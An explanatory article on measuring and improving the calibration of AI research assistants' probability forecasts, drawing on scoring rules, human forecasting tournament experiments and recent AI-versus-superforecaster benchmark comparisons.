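# Improving AI research assistants' calibration with methods from human forecasting tournaments

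## What calibration is and how it is measured

A forecasting tournament is a competition in which people give probabilities for future events, such as whether two governments will sign a treaty by a set date, and the organisers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. Tournaments have identified several techniques that make people's estimates more accurate, including short training courses, feedback on past forecasts and averaging many people's forecasts. Language models now produce such estimates too. Whether the same techniques help them depends a good deal on what is wrong with their probabilities, which takes some care to determine.

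An AI research assistant is a language model, usually with search and other tools, that gathers evidence and gives answers or estimates. *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training such systems, lists OpenAI Deep Research, Claude Research, Kimi-Researcher and Gemini Deep Research among the commercial examples. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a minimal design in which the model can only search the web, fetch a page or stop. The model searches and fetches until it has a pool of evidence, then writes a report from it. The report may include a probability, such as a 70% chance that a drug trial succeeds. The trial will either succeed or fail, so it isn't obvious what would make 70% the right number.

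### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Measuring this takes many forecasts, because a single outcome can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out that calibrated probabilities can be used to predict how many events will occur, but not which ones. For example, someone who funds twenty projects, each with a calibrated 30% chance of success, can plan for about six successes without knowing which projects will succeed. Höltgen also proves that if the probabilities are calibrated within each group of outcomes that matter equally, the policy with the higher expected value delivers more actual value in total.

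A forecaster can be well calibrated but lack discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. One of the hundred becomes pope, so events given 1% happened 1% of the time and the calibration is perfect. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Events given 10% happened 20% of the time, so the calibration is worse, but the forecast is more useful. The first forecaster gave the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened. Someone who always does this is calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone choose between cases.

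A model can also discriminate well without being calibrated. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen, and a model gives 60% to each of those 30 and 40% to each of the other 70. Its forecasts separate the two groups perfectly, but they are badly calibrated, because the 60% events always happen and the 40% events never do. Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. A correction fitted to past forecasts can turn 60% into something near 100%, but no correction can separate the events if the model gives every one of them 30%.

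### Scoring a set of forecasts

The Brier score, from Glenn Brier's 1950 paper on weather forecasts, rewards both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance and six happen, each of those six adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total and each of the other four adds 0.8² = 0.64. The average score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Of the 0.28, 0.2² = 0.04 is miscalibration, from the gap between the 80% forecast and the 60% observed. The remaining 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 comes from variation in the outcomes, and is what the forecaster would have scored by saying 60% every time. Reducing that part requires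 better discrimination between events that will happen and events that won't.

Ten forecasts are a small sample, though. Even if a forecaster is right to give each of ten events an 80% chance, six or fewer will happen about one time in eight. If only 60 out of 100 such events happen, bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

The same algebra explains why nobody can expect to gain by shading a forecast. Let q be the true probability and p the stated one. With probability q the event happens and costs (1 − p)²; otherwise it costs p². The expected score is

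q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

where the last step adds and subtracts q². The term q(1 − q) does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. So the expected score is best when forecasters report the probability they believe, and a score with this property is a proper scoring rule.

Not every reasonable-looking score is proper. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper behind Prophet Arena, a benchmark that scores models on live prediction-market questions, gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. If the score only counts who picked the likelier outcome, the two tie, because both picked yes. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 for Alice and 0.40 for Bob. Alice does better because the Brier score squares the distance between probability and outcome. Without the squaring, Alice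 would expect 0.48 and Bob 0.40, so the score would reward forecasters for rounding to 0% or 100%.

With several groups of forecasts the Brier score splits into three terms, which Allan Murphy worked out in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this from the expression above, applied group by group. Reliability is the miscalibration term, averaged over the groups. Uncertainty is the score for always giving the overall base rate. Resolution is the spread of the groups' observed frequencies around that base rate, so it rewards discrimination. To see it work, add to the ten 80% forecasts another ten of 20%, two of which come true. Eight of the twenty events happen, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Reliability is 0.02, because half the forecasts carry an error of 0.04 and the rest carry none. The groups' frequencies,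 60% and 20%, each lie 0.2 from the base rate, so resolution is 0.04. The total is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) offers a simple test of whether a forecast is useful at all: resolution should exceed reliability. Here it does, narrowly. (The vocabulary is a mess. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces the miscalibration term through the names validity, reliability and calibration loss.)

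Since uncertainty depends on the questions, Brier scores from different question sets are not comparable. Even within one set, questions with probabilities near 50% affect the score most. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin flips gets a better overall score, about 0.10.

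The log score penalizes errors about rare events more heavily than the Brier score does. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. It is also proper, and values closer to zero are better. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.98, and a forecast of 0.1% would raise it only to 0.998. The log score would fall from −4.6 to −6.9, and for a forecast of 0% it would be minus infinity.

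On the log odds scale, 1% and 0.1% are far apart. The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, about 1.39 for 80%, 2.20 for 90% and 4.60 for 99%. The step from 90% to 99% is therefore slightly bigger than the step from 50% to 90%. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Suppose an estimate starts at 20%, which is −1.39, and a piece of evidence is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The evidence adds log 4 = 1.39 and raises the estimate to 50%. A second, independent piece of the same strength raises it to 80%.

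Researchers who want to measure miscalibration alone usually report the expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into bins by probability, often ten of them, and find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. For the ten 80% forecasts, the error is 0.20. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the result depends on the choice of bins, and that a model can bring the error towards zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence, the same trick as in the conclave example.

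*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) rechecked a correction method for image classifiers that an earlier paper had recommended because of its low calibration error. On one standard set of images, the method cut the miscalibration term to about a seventh, but it also more than doubled the Brier score and raised the share of misclassified images from about 5% to 11%.

The usual measure of discrimination alone is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of one model, each with a different scoring rule, and the version with the lowest calibration error did not have the highest AUC. A calibration figure alone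 is probably never enough to decide which forecaster is better.

### Getting a probability out of a language model

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. Turtel and colleagues gave the model the question, the exact conditions for a yes, the closing date and summaries of recent news, and told it to end its answer with a number between 0 and 1. The model writes this number the same way it writes any other text.

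Another way to get a probability from a model is to sample repeatedly. A model usually draws its output at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. One can ask the same yes-or-no question ten times and use the share of yes answers as the probability.

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes while producing an answer, instead of from the written answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" can serve as the estimate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a finer version, which takes the model's output up to "0." and uses the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. Each digit stands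 for the midpoint of its range, such as 0.75 for 7. If 7 has a probability of 60% and 8 has 40%, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.79.

Asking a model for the probability of an event seems to give better forecasts than asking it yes or no several times and using the share of yes answers. The Prophet Arena team compared the two methods on 100 events. GPT-5's stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.165 and a calibration error of 0.020, while its share of yes answers in ten samples had 0.239 and 0.071. All five models tested had worse Brier scores with the counting method, although two had slightly lower calibration error. The team attributes the worse scores to the coarse steps of 0.1 that ten samples allow. That can't explain the whole gap, because rounding to the nearest tenth adds less than 0.001 to a Brier score on average, and chance variation across ten samples adds at most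 0.025. A more likely explanation is that a model whose evidence points to 70% will answer yes on almost every run, which puts the share near 100%. Consistent with this, GPT-5's score improved to 0.181 when the team weighted each yes or no by a confidence rating the model gave with it.

Studies disagree on whether stated or token probabilities are better calibrated. Most use quiz-style questions, where the probability is the model's confidence that its own answer is correct. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, often with half the calibration error. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports the opposite on a multiple-choice test in African languages, with a calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, but no real difference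 in English. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, may have found why such studies disagree. They kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. This changed the gap in calibration error between the two methods by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average gap of 0.304.

Most users don't have this choice because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, they see only the text. They also can't look up how far to trust that text. The two researchers checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

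### Four ways for a probability to be wrong

Two forecasters can have the same bad Brier score for quite different reasons, and what helps one may hurt the other.

Overconfidence means giving probabilities that are too far from 50%. Suppose events given a 90% probability happen 70% of the time, and events given 10% happen 30% of the time. This forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but their Brier score is 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.25, the same as if they had given every event 50%.

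Hedging means giving probabilities closer to 50% than the evidence supports. A forecaster who says 60% for events that happen 90% of the time, and 40% for events that happen 10% of the time, gets an average Brier score of 0.18. Saying 90% and 10% instead would improve the score to 0.09, since lower is better.

A lean towards yes or no pushes every forecast in the same direction. If events given 50% happen 40% of the time and events given 30% happen 20% of the time, each forecast is ten percentage points too high. Moving forecasts towards 50% helps correct overconfidence, but here it would make the 30% forecasts worse. A lean is easy to spot because the average forecast differs from the share of events that happen.

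Random noise is variation in forecasts that has no basis in the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 60%, but an assistant returns 50% on half its runs and 70% on the other half. The average is right, but each run is off by 10 percentage points, so the expected Brier score is 0.25 instead of the 0.24 it would get by always answering 60%. In a table comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies, noise is easy to mistake for overconfidence because, over many such questions, events given 70% happen only 60% of the time, and so do events given 50%.

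Averaging many runs removes noise but leaves bias unchanged, while a fixed correction can remove bias but won't make the runs agree. For this reason *Partial Information Framework* (2015), on combining forecasts, recommends eliminating bias before combining. Turtel and colleagues estimate how much of a difference in Brier score comes from bias, noise and information relevant to the outcome. Their models reached similar scores with different mixtures of the three.

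### Testing on questions with known answers

Events can take months or years to resolve, so researchers often run a backtest, in which they score a model on questions whose outcomes they already know and try to restrict it to information available on an earlier date. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data end. Paleka and colleagues caution that the published cutoff is a guideline and that some models seem to know of later events.

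Leakage occurs when a model in a backtest gets information from after the forecast date. This information can come from the training data or from search. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes that date filters on search let later pages through. The question itself can also reveal the answer. A model that can tell it is facing a 2025 backtest can work out that "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" must resolve to no, because it could not have resolved to yes before 2026, when she would have turned 100.

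Even slight leakage can greatly improve a forecast's score. An honest forecast of 60% for an event that happened has a squared error of 0.16. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the error falls to 0.04, which is three quarters of the reduction that full knowledge of the answer would give. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) proves that the same proportion holds for any forecast that moves halfway to the outcome. It also shows that the usual check, comparing scores on questions from before and after the cutoff, doesn't work. Models legitimately have more information about the period near their cutoff, and four of five leading models looked contaminated on questions that had all resolved after their training data ended.

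## What improved human forecasters in tournaments

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament in forecasting world events. Five university-based teams competed, each with its own volunteers. The Good Judgment Project, led by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley, did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after two years. *Forecasting Tournaments*, a short account of the competition, explains that the project beat the simple average of the crowd by combining training, teamwork, selection of the best forecasters and statistical methods for aggregating forecasts. Because the project used all of these together, its win is weak evidence for any one of them, but it also ran randomised experiments on its volunteers during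 the tournament, which are much more informative.

### Testing training and teamwork

IARPA set questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. It wanted hard questions, so it avoided events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Questions stayed open for about three months on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time. The project scored the forecasts with Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question this gives twice the usual score, so always saying 50% scores 0.5.

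*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the tournament's first two years. The first year began with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Their average age was 36, and 83% were men. They were paid the same regardless of accuracy, though a leaderboard showed the best scores. About 1,600 of them stated probabilities directly, and the rest traded in prediction markets, which the paper does not cover.

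The researchers randomly assigned the first group to one of two short courses or to no training. They also randomly assigned each person to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join an online team of up to 25. Because people chose which questions to answer, the researchers' main analysis compared each score with other scores on the same question.

Training and teamwork both helped in both years. Seeing other people's forecasts helped too, but less than being in a team, so teams must have gained from more than each other's numbers. These are the average scores in the second year, for questions open at least a month:

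| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training cut the scores of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork cut them by about 18% (lower scores are better). Training helped people in teams less, improving their scores in the middle weeks but not in the first or last. The experiment may slightly understate the effect of training because some people in the untrained group had taken one of the courses the year before.

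### What the training contained

The first-year course in probabilistic reasoning took about 45 minutes, and no later version took more than an hour. It taught people to:

- find a class of comparable past events and start from its base rate
- extend historical trends, with caution
- average several estimates, such as polls, models and expert panels
- use mathematical models where they exist
- watch for predictable errors, including overconfidence and neglect of base rates.

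The other first-year course, on scenario thinking, taught forecasters to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes do not add up to more than 100%. It also improved accuracy. The project later merged the two courses and added advice on politics, such as working out what the powerful players want.

The project ran the training experiment in all four years. Among people who worked alone, those trained in probabilistic reasoning had Brier scores 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than those without training. These figures exclude anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer. Excluding people after random assignment could have made the two groups less alike, but Mellers and colleagues included nearly everyone in their analysis and still found a clear benefit.

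A bigger worry is that the effect looks small among newcomers. In the second, third and fourth years, training improved the scores of first-time participants by 10%, 3% and 7%. If training did nothing, gaps at least that large would turn up 7%, 30% and 6% of the time, so none of those years is convincing alone. But trained newcomers did better in all three years, and the effect was very clear in the first year, when everyone was new, so it is probably real and modest. The same project ran all four years with overlapping participants, which is weaker replication than a test by an unconnected team.

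Nobody knows which part of the course improved the forecasts. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used. Forecasts marked as using comparison classes scored better, while the advice on politics made no visible difference. But people chose when to use each principle, so this is only a correlation. Forecasts marked as using post-mortem analysis scored worst, presumably because people write post-mortems after things go wrong.

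Researchers writing in Scientific American report that people randomly assigned to an hour of training later revised their forecasts more often and in smaller steps, and were more accurate. More frequent revision can't fully explain the gain in accuracy, because it remained when Mellers and colleagues controlled for the number of forecasts per question. But some of the gain may depend on returning to a question over weeks, which an AI research assistant doesn't do when asked for a single estimate.

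### Confidence and calibration over three years

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. It compared the probability people gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often such outcomes happened. Overconfidence is the amount by which the stated probability exceeded that frequency.

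| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training halved the overconfidence of people who worked alone, more by lowering their confidence than by making them right more often. The effect lasted all year. Teamwork improved accuracy more than calibration.

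Even the untrained people were fairly well calibrated. Earlier studies, mostly in laboratories, had found overconfidence of about nine points on average. Calibration was worst when people claimed to be certain. They gave 100% in 7.8% of their forecasts, and 84% of those forecasts were right. Moore and colleagues say they can't explain why their forecasters did so well. Regular feedback may have helped, but every group received scores, so the experiment can't measure its effect. People with three years' experience were no better calibrated than people with one.

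Overconfidence of this size worsens Brier scores very little. On the usual scale, a steady gap of 4.3 percentage points adds 0.043², or about 0.002. Training improved scores by about 0.015 in the middle weeks of the second year, after halving the scores in the first table to fit that scale. Larger gaps at particular confidence levels, such as 100%, add something, but the reduction in average overconfidence explains only a small part of the gain. Most of it must have come from better discrimination. Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and discrimination, with much stronger statistical evidence for discrimination.

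### What selection can explain

The largest differences in the tournament are the hardest to interpret. After the first year, the project named the 60 best performers (about the top 2%) superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. In the middle weeks of the second year, these teams scored 0.19, compared with 0.28 for ordinary trained teams.

The project did not assign superforecasters to the elite teams at random. A fair test of those teams would have left a random half of the top performers where they were, but the project had no such control group. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

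Skill explains some of the difference. The top performers' scores did not drift back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the first year's results had been only luck. Mellers and colleagues (2015) report the same for two years in a row in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used two seasons of a tournament to study how to spot good forecasters, and found that intelligence tests taken beforehand consistently predicted accuracy. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, found that political knowledge and open-mindedness also predicted it. The elite teams may also have helped, but these results mean that the gap between superforecasters and everyone else is not the effect of a technique,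 so telling a person or a model to behave like a superforecaster is unlikely to reproduce it.

### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for why a course about biases helped even though curing overconfidence accounts for so little of the gain. It splits each improvement into three parts, which it illustrates with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. The base rate is 25%, and a forecaster who always says 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.19 on the usual scale.

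Information improves the expected score. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, for an expected score of 0.125. Bias worsens the score. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will always say 36%, for an expected score of 0.20. Noise, which is variation in forecasts unrelated to the outcome, also worsens it. A forecaster who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 0% half the time and 50% half the time. Their average forecast is still a correct 25%, but their expected score is 0.25.

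Real events have no list of tosses, so the model uses a hidden quantity Z\*, which stands for everything that bears on the event. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. Z\* follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and its mean is set to give the right base rate. The forecaster has an impression of it, Z, which is also normally distributed. Then:

- bias = E[Z] − E[Z\*], the average error of the impression
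- information = Cov(Z, Z\*), the part of the impression that moves with the truth
- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*), the rest of its variation.

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 allows perfect foresight. The forecaster states the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Z is their impression and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is the rational answer for someone who believes their impression has no bias or noise, so any bias or noise they haven't noticed carries over into the forecast.

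Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They worded every question so that yes meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. For untrained people working alone, they estimated bias at 0.46, information at 0.34 and noise at 0.91. A bias of 0.46 would turn a 19% base rate into a 33% forecast, so these people overestimated the chance of change. In the trained group, noise was lower, at 0.70, but bias was 0.45 and information was still 0.34.

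To convert these differences into shares of the Brier score, the researchers replaced the comparison group's values with the other group's, one part at a time. Each replacement's effect depends on which replacements came before it, so they averaged the effects over all six possible orders. The last three columns below show how much each part reduced the comparison group's score.

| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
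|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, untrained people | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork, trained people | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecaster teams instead of ordinary trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The project designed the training to reduce biases, but nearly 90% of its benefit for people working alone came from reducing noise. This also explains how training could improve discrimination without giving people any information. Noise obscures the difference between strong and weak cases, so reducing it lets forecasts better reflect what people already know. Teamwork reduced noise too, and it was the only randomised intervention that clearly reduced bias.

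In this model, however, noise includes overconfidence, and bias means only a lean towards yes or no. The model also uses one set of values for a whole group. If one person habitually answers ten points too high and another ten points too low, the difference counts as noise even though each person is perfectly consistent. So the result doesn't show that trained people would give steadier answers if asked the same question twice.

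Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term could also absorb systematic errors that the model leaves out. They tested this in a small experiment where people predicted the moves of game-playing programs. Some people saw earlier moves with random errors added, others saw errors in one direction only, and others saw extra rounds. The model correctly identified which part the researchers had changed. This result supports the method, though the tournament data are much messier.

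Satopää and colleagues also found a flaw in the tournament. About ten days before questions closed, the superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams because they pushed unlikely events too close to 0%. The researchers suspect that the superforecasters were trying to finish first. Moving a forecast from 5% to 0.5% improves the score slightly if the event doesn't happen and raises the penalty from 0.90 to 0.99 if it does. If the event really has a 5% chance, this worsens the expected score but can improve the chance of winning. A proper scoring rule therefore rewards honest forecasts only from people who care about their score rather than their rank.

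### The argument for carrying a technique over to models

If a technique made people more accurate, the natural argument for trying it on a language model has three premises:

1. The technique corrects a particular fault in people.
2. Models have that fault.
3. The technique acts on the fault in models as it does in people.

A technique can work in people for a reason other than correcting the fault we want to fix in a model. Bias hardly changed in people who took the tournament course, so the course's success is not evidence that it would stop a model from neglecting base rates. A result can also come from selection. Forming a superforecaster team is equivalent to choosing the most accurate model, which is sensible but does not improve the model one already has.

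Models may not be overconfident, or may be underconfident. Suppose a model hedges like the forecaster described earlier, who gave 60% to events that happen 90% of the time and scored 0.18. A warning about overconfidence that moves the model to 55% would worsen its score to 0.21. Faults also differ between models. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that each of the 16 models it covers is either too optimistic or too pessimistic when it has to work out a probability for itself. Fourteen are too optimistic and two Anthropic models, an Opus and a Sonnet, are too pessimistic, so a correction for optimism would make those two worse.

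A technique that helps people may work differently on a model with the same fault. In a second paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Some of the noise in a crowd comes from people with opposite habits, which cancel out when their forecasts are averaged. Ten runs of one model share the same habits, so averaging them leaves those habits in place. The benefits of teamwork may also depend on motives that a model lacks. Satopää and colleagues suggest that team members avoided rash forecasts partly because a bad miss would lower their status.

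Human forecasters took a short training course, whereas Turtel and colleagues trained models by rewarding them for good forecasts. The researchers used the same three-part analysis to see what had changed. The version rewarded with the Brier score improved mostly through better information, with little change in noise. The version rewarded with the log score had the least noise, and two others became noisier than the original model. None of these results closely matches the human pattern, so the fact that training reduced noise in people is a poor guide to what it will do in a model.

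*OptimismBench* also shows that a technique can appear to correct a fault without correcting it. When the scenario stated the base rate, every model reported it exactly and the lean disappeared. This shows that models can copy a number they are given, but in practice an AI research assistant has to decide which past events are comparable and find out how often they happened. The lean could easily return at either step.

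A technique can still help when one of the premises is false. For example, asking a model to break a question into parts might prompt it to run more searches, even if it lacks the human weakness the method was meant to fix. The direct test is to run the same model on the same questions with and without the technique and compare the scores. If the scores improve, measuring bias, information and noise separately can show whether the technique worked for the reason the human evidence suggested.

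## How well language models forecast and where their probabilities go wrong

In mid-2025, professional human forecasters clearly beat the best AI systems at predicting news events. By late 2026, the best systems were about level with them. Systems that accurate have fewer faults left for techniques from human forecasting to correct, but we can't tell from their overall accuracy which faults remain, or whether an ordinary AI research assistant forecasts nearly as well.

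### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests AI systems on questions about events that have not happened yet and compares their accuracy with superforecasters'. Half the questions are dataset questions, which fill a template with a data series such as a share price or an economic indicator. The rest are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. With each market question, forecasters see the platform's probability, or price, as it stood ten days before the forecast is due.

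Developers can enter ForecastBench with systems that use search tools, extra training or several models. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several entries were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading entry, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then uses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

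If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, it would do so 14% to 16% of the time. These probabilities are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it either. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with a win for the AI systems.

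AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, which was less surprising because a model can look up a lot of data and work out base rates quickly. Market questions more often need judgement about one-off events, so the institute gave more weight to Cassi's system also ranking above the superforecasters on those questions.

The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different market questions, so their raw scores are not comparable. ForecastBench allows for this by comparing each forecaster's Brier score with that of the market price on the same questions. The details come from Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 where the market scored 0.1003, a margin of 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220. ForecastBench then converts each margin into an index, on which 50 is the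 score for always saying 50% and 100 is perfect foresight:

index = 100 × (1 − √(average market score − margin)).

In August 2026 the average market score was 0.0769, so the superforecasters scored 75.6, calculated as 100 × (1 − √0.0596), and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

Four months earlier, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported scores of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. The superforecasters' forecasts had not changed since then, but newer questions had proved harder for the market, which lowers the index for any given margin. The AI improvement still looks genuine, because the best AI system was slightly worse than the market price in April, when the market price would have scored 76.3, and Cassi's system was well ahead of the market by August.

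### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs live contests between people and bots (AI systems that submit forecasts automatically). In its FutureEval series, ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the platform answer some of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 design. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus took the median forecast of the ten professionals and the median of ten leading bots, chosen by their scores on other questions.

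The score for each question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
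| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would score −20.03 by giving about 65% to an outcome that the professionals gave 80%, and −0.26 by giving it 79.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either side could still be modestly better.

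Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, a bot was in first place on 20 August 2026 and AI systems held five of the top ten places. These standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had argued a year earlier that models could not compete with the best people.

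Most of the leading bots are specialised systems, and someone who asks a general model for a probability will probably get a worse forecast. Metaculus tests this by giving many models the same short prompt and a news search. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these simple bots came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best one, which used GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses, reports that a simple bot using Claude 4.5 Sonnet placed 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, but only 33rd of the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

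The gap between language models and top human forecasters may be closing. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated that general models were about six months behind specialised ones and would match top people by the end of the year. Performance also depends on reasoning effort. Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of effort, and every model did better at the higher level. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points at the higher level and 4.6 at the standard one, on a scale where zero is average.

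### Objections to the comparisons

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied to the ForecastBench announcement within days. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that the benchmark compares the newest AI systems with forecasts that people made in July 2024. Those people also worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update theirs. The objection is fair, since the tournament experiments found that teamwork improves accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time and has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results from that round seem to be out as of early December.

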